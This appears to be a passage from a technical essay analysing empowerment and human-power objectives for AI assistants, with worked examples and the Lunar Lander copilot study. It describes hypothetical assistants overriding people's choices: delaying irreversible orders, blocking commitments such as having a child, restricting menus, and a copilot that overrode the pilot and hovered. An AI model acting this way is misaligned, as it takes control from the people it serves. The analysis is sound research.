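A longer menu increases $\log_2 k$, but it also increases the term that the formula subtracts. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $e^b + k - 1 = \zeta k$, so the best length is

$$k^* = \frac{e^b - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\zeta = 2$, this is about 6 items for a person with $b = 2$ and about 19 for a person with $b = 3$. The table shows what happens on either side of the peak when $b = 2$.

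| Items on the menu | Channel capacity | Chance of getting the wanted item | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 2.58 bits | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 4.32 bits | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 41 | 5.36 bits | 16% | about 0 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 7% | −1.05 bits |

Power can fall below zero here because none of the possible goals is already satisfied when the person chooses. With more than about 41 items, this person has less power than if the assistant had offered only one. Menus of 4 and 10 items both come within 0.08 bits of the best menu, so the assistant has little reason to find the exact best size.

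At the best menu length, the person still gets the wrong item four times in ten. At $b = 3$, with 19 items, they get it wrong almost half the time. Many people would trade some of that variety for fewer mistakes, and a larger $\zeta$ makes the assistant do so. At $\zeta = 3$ and $b = 2$, the best menu has 3 items and the person succeeds 79% of the time. Heitzig and Potham prefer $\zeta = 2$ partly because it makes the scale symmetric. Complete control over $k$ outcomes then scores log₂ k, and leaving the same outcomes entirely to chance scores −log₂ k. This symmetry is unrelated to how many mistakes a real person would accept for a longer menu.

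The formula can also favor giving fewer options to people who choose badly, which they might resent. With $\zeta = 2$, a menu of two items scores higher than a menu of one only if the person would pick the right item at least 71% of the time. If the assistant's estimate for someone is below that level, offering a single item scores higher. The person's freedom to choose then depends on the assistant's estimate of $b$, which could be wrong or out of date.

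The assistant can also try to raise $b$. Heitzig and Potham let $b$ vary with the situation, which gives the assistant a reason to put people in situations where they choose well. Raising $b$ from 2 to 3, with the best menu in each case, increases the person's power from 1.09 to 2.40 bits.

Better organization helps too. A flat list of 36 items gives a person with $b = 2$ only 0.13 bits of power. If the assistant sorts the same items into six groups of six, and the person picks the right group as reliably as the right item within it, their power rises to 2.19 bits, before any discount for the extra step. So the result limits how many options the person should face at once, but the full catalogue can still be large if it is well indexed.

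Effective empowerment has no such limit, even though it uses the person's real behaviour. Suppose a person with $b = 2$ always wants the same item. When the menu grows from 6 items to 20, they get that item 28% of the time instead of 60%, but their effective empowerment rises from 1.91 bits to 3.91 bits. It rises because their mistakes are spread over more outcomes, and mutual information counts each mistaken choice as influence because it still determines what happens.

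All of this has been proved only for one model of choice, which assumes that every wrong item is equally tempting and every item is harmless. The proof therefore doesn't cover whether to hand over dangerous means. Heitzig and Potham report no test with people.

### Options a person can find

People can have options they will never discover, and long menus are a mild case of this problem. In the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell gives the extreme example of a fairly short sequence of keystrokes that you could type right now to gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Measured by channel capacity, you are as empowered as if you already had this money.

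Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised the same issue in a comment on the work of Du and colleagues. He liked the idea of assistants that increase human control, but argued that researchers should measure power by the policies people can discover through their own thinking. He warned that assuming people act optimally could create strange incentives. For example, an assistant could hand someone an unlabelled control panel for a power station and count every setting as a new option.

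In a short talk in 2020, Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, sketched an alternative based on how the person learns and decides, rather than on how well an ideal policy would achieve each goal. The measure is the person's average success over many goals, given what they would do with each goal and their experience so far. An opportunity therefore doesn't raise the score of someone who lacks the knowledge to use it.

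The menu result is a small worked example of this idea, in which $b$ represents everything about how the person thinks. A realistic version would need a model of human thought good enough to predict what people would discover in unfamiliar situations, and Turner said accurate models of humans seem hard to get. He was also pessimistic about assistants that must pick out "the human" from everything else in their environment.

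A measure based on discoverable policies can be calculated without assuming that the person's beliefs about the world are true. In Heitzig and Potham's approach, the assistant uses the person's beliefs to predict what they would do, and its own model of the world to predict what would happen as a result. If someone believes that a broken lift works, the assistant predicts that they will wait for it and that it will never come. Telling them to take the stairs therefore increases their power, even though it adds no new route.

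### Steps that the person can't undo

The options a person has now also depend on the choices they made earlier. Imagine a house where a kitchen, a study and a bedroom open off a hall. A chute leads from the hall down to a cellar with two vaults off it. The person can stay put or move between connected places in either direction, except that they cannot climb back up the chute.

Every move works, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of places the person can reach within the horizon.

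| Where the person is | Horizon of 1 step | Horizon of 2 steps | Horizon of 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 5 places, 2.32 bits | 7 places, 2.81 bits | 7 places, 2.81 bits |
| Kitchen | 2 places, 1 bit | 5 places, 2.32 bits | 7 places, 2.81 bits |
| Cellar | 3 places, 1.58 bits | 3 places, 1.58 bits | 3 places, 1.58 bits |

With a horizon of one step, the cellar scores higher than the kitchen because it has two doors and the kitchen has one. An assistant choosing between them would send the person down the chute to the cellar. With a horizon of two steps, the kitchen scores higher because the person can go back to the hall and on to somewhere else. The cellar's score does not rise with a longer horizon.

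This generalizes to any world where moves always work and nothing else changes. Suppose a person moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Every state they can eventually reach from $s'$ was also reachable from $s$, by making this move first. So with a long enough horizon, a move never increases the number of reachable states. The number stays the same if the person can get back to $s$, and otherwise falls by at least one, because $s$ itself is now out of reach.

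The assistant's best response to the chute, if possible, is to put up a ladder, which lets the person reach all seven places from anywhere in the building. If there is no ladder, the assistant could board up the chute. This reduces the person's options from seven places to four, or 2 bits, but they keep those four for good. If the assistant leaves the chute open, the person has 2.81 bits until they use it and 1.58 bits from then on.

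Which of these scores higher depends on how likely the person is to use the chute. Suppose the assistant maximizes the discounted sum of the person's empowerment, with a horizon of at least three steps and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9. Boarding up the chute then scores higher if the person has more than about a 22% chance of using it at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold falls to about 2%, because the higher discount factor gives more weight to the time the person would spend in the cellar.

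So the assistant closes the chute only to people who will probably use it. That is sensible if they would fall in by accident, but if they want to live in the cellar, closing the chute prevents the one thing they were trying to do.

### Measuring irreversibility from the assistant's side

Researchers had already looked for ways to stop AI systems from doing irreversible damage while working on a task. The usual approach is to subtract a penalty for side effects from the task reward.

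Relative reachability, which Krakovna and others proposed in 2018, compares the states that the system can still reach with those it could have reached if it had done nothing. Write $R(x \to y)$ for how easily the system can get from $x$ to $y$: 1 if it is already there, less if it needs more steps, and 0 if it can't get there at all. If $s$ is the present state and $s^0$ is the state that would have followed from doing nothing, the penalty is the average loss over all states $y$:

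$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y} \max\left(0,\; R(s^0 \to y) - R(s \to y)\right)$$

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and others proposed in 2020, uses a set of extra goals instead of states. For each one it compares Q-values. As Daniel Filan explains when he interviews Turner on the podcast AXRP (2021), a Q-value measures how well an agent can achieve its goal if it takes a particular action in a particular state. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for action $a$ is

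$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $i$ runs over the extra goals. The absolute value matters: it penalizes the system for becoming better at those goals as well as for becoming worse.

Both methods would discourage a robot from smashing a vase that it can't mend. But as Heitzig and Potham point out, both measure the options an action removes for the system, not for people. Suppose an assistant locks a person in a room and keeps the key. It can unlock the door at any time, so it can still reach nearly every state and its Q-values hardly change. The penalty is close to zero, although the person has lost every option outside the room. If the assistant instead gives the person the only key, its own abilities shrink and the penalty goes up, even though the person is better off.

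Neither method penalizes an idle assistant, so neither gives it a reason to free a person who is already trapped. An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment does have a reason, but it also has a reason to interfere with someone who would prefer to be left alone.

Turner has nevertheless described attainable utility preservation as an indirect attempt to preserve human power. The description has some merit, since a system that avoids gaining power has fewer ways to take it from others. But the locked room example shows that the connection is weak, because the assistant can reduce the person's power without gaining any, by turning a key it already holds.

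Heitzig and Potham describe their measure of capability as a hybrid of relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. Like the first, it depends on whether certain states are attainable, and like the second, it evaluates an agent against many possible goals. They apply it to the person instead of the assistant, so locking the room lowers the score and handing over the key does not.

### Asking before acting

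If a person asks for something irreversible, the assistant can check whether they meant it. Heitzig and Potham work out how often it should check in a simple case.

The person wants the assistant to do either A or B, but presses the wrong button with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. The assistant commits in advance to act only after $k$ matching answers in a row, where $k = 1$ means obeying immediately and $k = 2$ means asking for one confirmation. If the answers don't all match, the person starts again. If they do, the assistant acts and the game ends, even if every answer was a mistake.

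Each round takes $k$ steps. The person gets what they want with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ and the opposite with probability $\varepsilon^k$. Otherwise they start again, with probability $q = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k - \varepsilon^k$. Adding up the chances of succeeding in the first round, the second and so on, with a discount of $\gamma_h$ for every step the person has to wait, gives a capability of

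$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\varepsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma_h^k\, q}$$

A larger $k$ makes the wrong result much less likely but takes longer. The figures below are for a fairly patient person ($\gamma_h = 0.99$) with an error rate of 10%.

| Matching answers required | Chance that the assistant finally does the wrong thing | Average steps until it acts | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
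| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The best choice is $k = 2$, the order plus one confirmation. A second confirmation would remove most of the remaining errors, but they are already so rare that removing them isn't worth the extra wait.

The number of confirmations the assistant should ask for depends on the person's patience. At $\gamma_h = 0.999$ it should ask for two, and at $\gamma_h = 0.9$ it should obey without asking. The number also depends on the person's error rate. With $\gamma_h$ at 0.99, the assistant should ask for none if the error rate is below about 1%, one at 10%, and two at 20%. At 49% it should again ask for none, because a person who answers almost at random will keep failing to confirm correct orders.

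Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant that maximizes channel capacity would have no reason to ask a person to confirm a choice. Channel capacity is measured from the button press. If one button reliably produces A and the other reliably produces B, the person has 1 bit, whether or not they pressed the button they meant to. Requiring a second press to confirm leaves this at 1 bit, because the person can still reliably get either A or B. If the measure discounts later outcomes, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the delay makes asking strictly worse.

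This depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the channel. If the designer treats the person's intention as the input, a slip of the finger is noise between the intention and the outcome. With a 10% error rate, the capacity is 0.53 bits without a confirmation and 0.91 bits with one, ignoring the delay. An assistant for someone with a hand tremor could therefore maximize channel capacity and still ask for confirmation. The argument holds for mistakes that happen before the action, such as misreading a label, because the standard definition doesn't include that part of the process.

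The positive result also calls for caution because it assumes that each answer is an independent chance to get things right. Many people click "yes" on confirmation boxes out of habit, and someone who has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again. If the person always confirms whatever they ordered, one confirmation leaves the error rate at 10% and lowers their capability from 0.891 to 0.882.

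If the assistant also cares about the person's later power, it has a less welcome incentive to delay irreversible orders. The person has up to 1 bit while A and B are both available, but loses that choice once the assistant carries out such an order. Heitzig and Potham accept this incentive, but expect the assistant to obey eventually, since a person whose orders never take effect can't attain either goal. They avoid the issue in their calculation by making the assistant commit to $k$ beforehand and consider only the person's power at the next state. If the assistant could change its mind at every step, it would have a reason to ask again each time the person confirmed, because asking would keep both options open a little longer.

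### Choices that give up other choices

An assistant can ask for confirmation to check that a person means what they say, but this doesn't help if they do and the result still counts as a loss under the objective. Myers and colleagues consider this perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment, and their example of a family that decides to have a child is harder to deal with than it first looks.

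Lengthening the horizon can only make the decision to have a child look worse, by the same reasoning as for the chute. A child brings many new possibilities later in life, but before having one, the parents could already reach all of those futures, as well as all the futures without a child. Afterwards, they can reach only the futures with a child. A horizon long enough for the assistant to recognize the cellar as a trap also makes it treat parenthood as one.

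Doing nothing can be irreversible too. A couple who wait long enough may lose the chance to have children, so the assistant has to compare the futures open to them with a child and without one, and both sets shrink over time. Whether or not the couple want a child, the assistant would tend to favour waiting until shortly before the chance disappears, and then whichever choice leaves more futures open.

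The conflict is also limited to when the couple are about to have a child. Before then, making it impossible for them to have one would immediately remove those futures and lower their score, so the objective rewards preserving their ability to have one. Similarly, the assistant had no reason to board up the chute until the person was likely to go down.

Perhaps the assistant should count the child's empowerment as well. In his essay, Cannell accepts that a powerful AI that empowers only specific people "may seek to end reproduction", and expects the problem to fade as it includes more of humanity. Whether it does depends on how the assistant combines people's scores. Heitzig and Potham use

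$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets how much extra weight goes to people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, two parents with 3 bits each give $P = 2$. Add a newborn with 0 bits and $P$ falls to −0.32. Even a child who grew up to have 3 bits would leave it at 1.42, because every extra person adds a positive term to the sum. Heitzig and Potham designed the formula to protect a fixed group of people, and they expect problems of population ethics if anyone applies it in very large contexts. If the designer lets the group grow, though, this formula makes the problem worse.

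Cannell's essay started a long exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often post. His central claim is that, because of instrumental convergence, a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values. One commenter asked what such an AI would do if she decided to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell replied that an AI that optimized only for her empowerment would never want her to give up.

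Stephen Zhao argued that the same difficulty arises with choices other than death. Tourists take submarines deep into the ocean, and environmental protesters have themselves tied to trees. At some point, people want to commit to a decision and accept the consequences, even if it leaves them with less power. He concluded that "human empowerment is not a safe target for optimization".

In one of his replies, Cannell argued that preventing suicide is right, and that this result counts in the objective's favour. He imagined a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a tumour in his brain. Beforehand, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. That is a good reason to protect Bob, but it depends on what he wants when he is well, not on how many futures he can reach. It also doesn't apply to the protester or the parents,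 who may endorse their choice before, during and after it.

Cannell also suggested that many apparent sacrifices convert one kind of power into another. The submarine trip costs money, but it brings knowledge and a story that impresses friends. This is plausible for some trips, but it means the assistant should support the trip only if it brings gains like these. The assistant would not help a tourist who wanted to see the seabed and tell nobody. Cannell accepts that there are real exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone.

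For these exceptions, he proposes using empowerment for a person's long-term interests and a learned model of their values for the short term. He also suggests matching the assistant's discount rate to the person's. Zhao objects that nobody knows where to put the boundary. If it is too near, the assistant is short-sighted, and if it is too far off, the assistant never lets you spend your money. Another problem is that the hardest cases are long-term decisions, such as having a child, taking a religious vow or emigrating for good, which people make knowing that they will close off alternatives for decades.

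The two also disagreed about the spacecraft-landing study by Du and colleagues. When the designers put too much weight on empowerment, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing. Zhao takes this as evidence that maximizing empowerment can stop people from doing what they set out to do. Cannell blames the assistant's short horizon. He argues that a real craft would eventually run out of fuel and crash, so an assistant that looked further ahead would land. He is probably right about spacecraft, because hovering uses up fuel and a safe landing keeps the crew alive for years, so landing preserves more options. But when waiting uses few resources and committing rules out many options, looking further ahead favours waiting.

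To support a commitment, the assistant needs some idea of what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham suggest a weighted sum over goals, which allows for this. Suppose a couple has 16 possible goals: a child, which would take three steps, and 15 journeys, each of which would take one. After the child arrives, only 3 of the journeys are still possible. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\zeta = 2$, having the child lowers the couple's power if all goals have equal weight, and raises it only if the child has more than about 58% of the total weight. The assistant would therefore have to infer the couple's goal and be fairly sure that they wanted a child.

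## Making the environment and the assistant predictable

In most of the examples so far, the same action always had the same result. When an action's result can vary, the term $H(S \mid A)$ in $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$ is above zero. An assistant can then raise the person's empowerment by making the results of their actions more predictable, without adding any new outcomes.

### Buttons that misfire

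Suppose a person has two buttons and two lamps, and each button lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time. If the person presses both equally often, each lamp lights half the time, so $H(S)$ is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once an observer knows which button they pressed is

$$H(S \mid A) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

This leaves the person with 0.53 bits of empowerment, and no other mix of presses gives more. If the assistant repairs the buttons, the person has 1 bit, so the 10% error rate was removing nearly half of their empowerment.

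Now suppose there are four buttons, each with its own lamp. Each button lights its own lamp 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. $H(S)$ is 2 bits, but $H(S \mid A)$ is 1.36 bits, so the person has only 0.64 bits of empowerment. An assistant choosing between this panel and one with two reliable buttons would install the smaller panel, which gives the person 1 bit. The larger panel scores higher only if each button lights its own lamp more than about 81% of the time.

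Removing buttons doesn't help by itself. If two of the four erratic buttons disappear, the other two still misfire, and losing an action can never increase channel capacity. Under this objective, fewer options are better only when that is necessary to get more dependable ones.

How a button fails also matters. If misfires on the two-button panel light no lamp, instead of the wrong one, the person has 0.9 bits, because nobody could confuse a failure with the result of pressing the other button. An assistant that can't repair the buttons can therefore add 0.37 bits by making them fail this way. With the same change, the four-button panel has 1.4 bits, more than the two reliable buttons provide.

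Goal-attainment power treats unreliability differently, through the exponent $\zeta$. Heitzig and Potham derive $\zeta > 1$ from an axiom they call reliability preference, under which shifting some capability from a harder goal to an easier one must increase the person's power. For $k$ goals, each attained with probability $p$, the power is $\log_2(k\,p^{\zeta})$. The table compares the panels when misfires light the wrong lamp.

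| Measure | Two reliable buttons | Four buttons at 70% | Reliability at which four buttons catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 1 bit | 0.64 bits | 81% |
| Goal-attainment power, $\zeta = 1$ | 1 bit | 1.49 bits | 50% |
| Goal-attainment power, $\zeta = 2$ | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 71% |
| Goal-attainment power, $\zeta = 3$ | 1 bit | 0.46 bits | 79% |

At $\zeta = 1$, the measure adds up the chances of success, and the erratic panel scores much higher. At $\zeta = 2$, the reliable panel scores slightly higher, and the gap widens as $\zeta$ increases.

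The choice of measure also affects which repair comes first. Improving a pair of buttons from 99% to 100% reliability adds 0.08 bits of channel capacity, while improving them from 50% to 51% adds 0.0003 bits. With goal-attainment power at $\zeta = 2$, the first repair adds 0.03 bits and the second adds 0.06. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity would therefore perfect a device that already works well before slightly improving one that works half the time, which is probably the wrong order for someone who depends on the worse device.

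Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, used simulations to measure how much noise can matter. They generated 50,000 situations with eight actions, five possible outcomes and random probabilities linking them. In each, a simulated person chose the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted. An observer who knew nothing about the person's goal would start with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about it and would learn, on average, only 0.50 bits from the outcome. Of the rest, 1.69 bits were lost to noise and 0.14 bits were lost because two goals sometimes called for the same action. These random worlds are much noisier than most things people use, since even the best action succeeded only about half the time, so noise would account for a smaller share of the loss with something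 like a light switch.

There is also a psychological reason to care about noise. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness. Seligman argued that people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random effects or none, and that being stuck in such situations can harm their mental health. Empowerment is low in both cases.

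### Why variance can reward noise

The variance proxy that Du and colleagues used has no term for leftover uncertainty. The variance of an outcome splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[S \mid A]\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid A)\right]$$

The first part is the spread that the person's actions explain, and the second is random spread around each action's average result. Mutual information falls when the random part grows, but the proxy counts that part as if the person controlled it.

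Suppose a person flies a drone, and their choices give its final position a variance of 4. Wind adds a variance of 1 in a sheltered yard or 16 on an exposed ridge, so the proxy, total variance, is 5 in the yard and 20 on the ridge. If both effects are normally distributed, the mutual information is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \text{control}/\text{noise})$, where control is the variance from the person's choices and noise is the variance from the wind. This gives 1.16 bits in the yard and 0.16 bits on the ridge. An assistant that maximized the proxy would send the drone to the ridge, where the person has much less control.

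In the extreme case, the person's controls don't work and a storm blows the drone around. The proxy is then very high, but the person's empowerment is zero, as it is for any agent whose actions don't affect the distribution of outcomes (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*).

Leaving noise out is harmless if it is small and the same everywhere. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning for mobile agents, shows why. If every state adds normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the leftover uncertainty is the constant $\ln(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e})$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how states rank, so the states with the most empowerment are those whose outcomes have the highest entropy. This supports measures based on the entropy of the outcomes but not those based on variance, which can rank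 states differently even without noise, as in the earlier corridor example.

Du and colleagues list varying noise as a limitation of their proxy. An assistant could address this by simulating each sequence of actions several times, estimating the random variation from the differences between repeats, and subtracting it. That would take more computation, and the proxy's main advantage is its speed.

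### Landing a simulated spacecraft

Du and colleagues tested the proxy in *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The landing site changes at random. The player loses points if the craft crashes, flies off the screen or runs out of time. Most people find the game very difficult because they have to react quickly with few controls.

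The assistant was a copilot that could fire the same six combinations of thrusters as the pilot. It received the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the pilot's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the landing site. It replaced the pilot's input only when it estimated that the input was worse than the best available action by more than a set margin.

The copilot's basic reward depended on landing at the right site, so the experiment did not test empowerment alone. In one version, Du and colleagues added the variance proxy to this reward, computing it from the craft's final positions in ten random simulated flights. They tried weights $c_{\text{emp}}$ from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best.

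Du and colleagues began with simulated pilots. An expert program that knew the landing site landed successfully 58.2% of the time by itself. They made four impaired versions of this program and trained copilots with each of them. They then tested every copilot with every pilot in 100 games, repeating this with 10 random seeds. The table shows each pilot's landing rate with its best copilot.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
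|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers left and right but never fires the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The empowerment bonus made the biggest difference for the pilot that often takes a wrong action. The ordinary copilot made this pilot slightly worse, while the copilot with the bonus nearly tripled its landing rate. For the pilot that repeats itself, the bonus made almost no difference. The comparison favours the bonus somewhat, because Du and colleagues tuned its weight for the best performance.

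Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each person practised for 25 games and then played 50 games with each copilot, without being told how the copilots differed. The order of the copilots varied so that practice would not favour either one. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats itself, and they were designed to keep learning during play.

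People landed successfully 17% of the time on average with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time when the copilot had the empowerment bonus (p < 0.0001). Everyone flew with a copilot in both conditions, so this result doesn't show how either copilot compares with flying alone.

The survey results were weaker. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last column gives the p-values, corrected for the number of questions.

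| Statement | With empowerment | Without | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander's movement | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls from me | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |
| The copilot did not provide enough assistance | 3 | 3.45 | 0.98 |
| The copilot provided too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.84 |
| The quality of the copilot improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.672 |
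| The copilot's actions made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |
| The copilot's assistance increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.21 |

Only the statement about making parts of the task easier showed a significant difference. People also reported more control with the empowerment bonus, but with 20 participants and seven questions, that difference could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, the average answer about overriding useful controls was above the midpoint of the scale. When asked which copilot they preferred, people most often gave the strongest preference for the one with the bonus, but the average answer was only 4.9.

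Participants' comments help explain the improvement. The copilot with the bonus slowed the craft and kept it steady, but gave the pilot less control over the side thrusters. Most participants adapted to this. The ordinary copilot was less consistent, and in one recorded flight it swung the craft left while the pilot was trying to go right.

The copilot's stabilizing behaviour emerged from the bonus, without the explicit rules, such as virtual barriers, that earlier designers of shared control had often added. It can't have come from $H(S \mid A)$, because the proxy leaves that term out. More likely, it emerged because a tumbling craft soon crashes wherever its thrusters push it, while a steady one can still reach many places. The study is good evidence that the proxy can make a difficult machine easier to fly, but it does not test whether an assistant would reduce noise for its own sake.

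### Why the copilot hovered

Increasing the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ made the copilot focus more on stability. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which is the failure that Zhao and Cannell disagreed about.

The structure of the reward makes this unsurprising. A craft in the air can still go to many places, but landing ends the game and leaves only one outcome. The copilot also collects the bonus at every step in the air. Suppose hovering gives a constant proxy value $v$, and landing now gives a single reward $L$. If the copilot discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$, hovering pays better when

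$$\frac{c_{\text{emp}}\,v}{1-\gamma} > L$$

The penalty for running out of time barely affects this, because with $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value. Using exact channel capacity instead of variance wouldn't remove the problem, because a finished game still has only one outcome.

The proxy also doesn't measure whether the craft would do what the pilot asks, which makes the problem worse. It only estimates where random thrusts could take the craft, so a copilot that ignores every command can get the same bonus as one that obeys. If the designers had included the copilot's behaviour in the pilot's channel, ignoring every command would have given the pilot an empowerment of 0.

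Including it creates a different difficulty. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) measured the mutual information between people's commands and what happened next, using data from several earlier studies. In one of these, the *Lunar Lander* study whose copilot method Du and colleagues had built on, this mutual information was lower for people who did better at the game. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the pilot's commands, so each command had less influence on the next moment. But a pilot who hasn't crashed can still influence the rest of the flight. When Reddy and colleagues measured the outcome up to 1,000 steps later, the correlation between mutual information and performance became positive.

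So an assistant that maximized influence over the next step might let the pilot crash, while one that looked only at the distant future might ignore the pilot for most of the flight. Reddy and colleagues say that choosing the right delay requires knowing the timescale on which the user wants control, and call this the main limitation on how generally their method applies. They also chose the longer delay for this game after seeing the negative result, so its success is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

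### The assistant as a source of noise

The assistant's own behaviour can make the person's actions unreliable. If the assistant carries out an order correctly 90% of the time and does the opposite the other 10%, the person is in the same position as someone whose two buttons misfire 10% of the time. The person's empowerment is then 0.53 bits, even if every machine works perfectly.

This gives the assistant a reason to react consistently. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) makes a similar proposal for teams of artificial agents. Agents that train together can settle into fixed routines that fail as soon as a partner behaves differently. To prevent this, the paper proposes rewarding transfer empowerment from one agent to another. Because capacity depends on what the partner *could* do, an agent can score well by being ready to react even if its partner nearly always does the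 same thing.

But consistency isn't enough if the person can't work out what their actions do. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a keyboard whose keys someone has shuffled. Each key still types exactly one letter, so the typist has just as much influence over the text, but most people would find the keyboard very hard to use. Reddy and colleagues therefore also count how closely the person's commands depend on the situation. Their score is

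$$I(x_t;\,(s_t, s_{t+1})) = I(s_t; x_t) + I(x_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the command and $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the states before and after it. The last term is the person's influence on the next state. The term $I(s_t; x_t)$ is low when people press keys at random in the same situation, which Reddy and colleagues take as a sign of confusion. It is also low when someone gives up and sends the same command every time.

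They used this score to train an interface with 12 people. Each person moved a cursor to targets with a mouse, but the interface rotated the direction of movement by some angle. It adjusted the angle to increase the score, without information about where the targets were. In under 30 minutes, people were reaching the targets much faster than with random rotations.

For most people, the interface settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which makes the cursor move in the opposite direction to the mouse. Every angle is equally consistent, so none has an advantage in the physical channel. People found complete reversal easier to learn than a turn of, say, 70 degrees. The score can therefore identify an interface that people can get used to, but it isn't higher for the one they would expect.

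This matters when people have no chance to adapt. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person pursues one of two goals and attains it 90% of the time. Otherwise, they fail in a way that doesn't reveal which goal they had. The mutual information between the goal and the result is 0.9 bits. It stays at 0.9 bits if someone swaps the results, so that pursuing either goal leads to the other, but a person who carries on as before then never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a measure cannot guarantee any level of success if relabelling the goals leaves it unchanged.

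### Labels and commitments

Goal-attainment power does distinguish between these cases, because it depends on what the person would do to attain each goal. Suppose two unlabeled buttons each reliably light a different lamp, and the person can press only once. They have to guess, so they get the lamp they want half the time. With $\zeta = 2$, their power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.25) = -1$ bit. Correct labels raise it to 1 bit, whereas channel capacity is 1 bit with or without labels.

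A label on an assistant's button is a kind of promise about what the assistant will do. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove Proposition 9, which is about binding promises in general. They assume that the assistant can commit in advance to any fixed rule of behaviour, and that there is one perfectly rational person, who thinks the assistant might do anything it hasn't ruled out. They also assume that none of the person's possible goals is about whether the assistant makes a commitment.

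Under these assumptions, an assistant that strictly maximizes their objective can do no better than to commit to the rule it would have followed anyway. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. The commitment doesn't change what the assistant does, so the person could ignore it and do exactly as well as before.
2. Because the person now knows what the assistant will do, they can choose the best response for each possible goal. Their chance of attaining a goal therefore stays the same or goes up.
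3. The objective increases whenever these chances do, so committing never lowers it.
4. By a similar argument, committing to some other rule can't score higher.

For example, suppose an assistant will bring a cart to the north gate at noon, but the person doesn't know whether to expect it there or at the south gate. They guess, and miss it half the time. If the assistant commits to the north gate, the person always catches it. With $\zeta = 2$, every goal that depends only on catching the cart then contributes 1 to the sum instead of 0.25.

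Heitzig and Potham note that an assistant that maximizes channel capacity would have no reason to do this, because the measure doesn't model the person's beliefs.

A person can't take in a promise that covers every detail of a complicated rule. Heitzig and Potham therefore consider an assistant with a limited number of buttons, each of which commits it to one way of behaving. The assistant should choose behaviours that together serve as many of the person's possible goals as possible, and serve them well. They suggest an approximate method similar to a standard one for clustering data. The assistant starts with one random goal per button and finds the best behaviour for each goal. It then assigns every other goal to the button that serves it best, works out a new behaviour for each group, and repeats this until little changes. A household robot might end up with one button for cooking and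 another for cleaning, but it would not know which the person wanted until they pressed one.

The assistant's incentive to make promises depends on how it models people. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham assume that the person expects the worst action the assistant hasn't ruled out. They say they chose this model to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. It could lead the assistant to make promises that a more trusting person doesn't need. The 2026 version assumes only that the person gives some weight to every action that remains possible.

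The theorem also assumes that the assistant's model of the world is correct. A real assistant could promise to follow a certain route and then find that a bridge is out. A binding promise would stop it from taking another route unless the promise allowed for this. The proof covers only one person. With several people, better information about the assistant could lead them to respond to each other in ways that leave some worse off.

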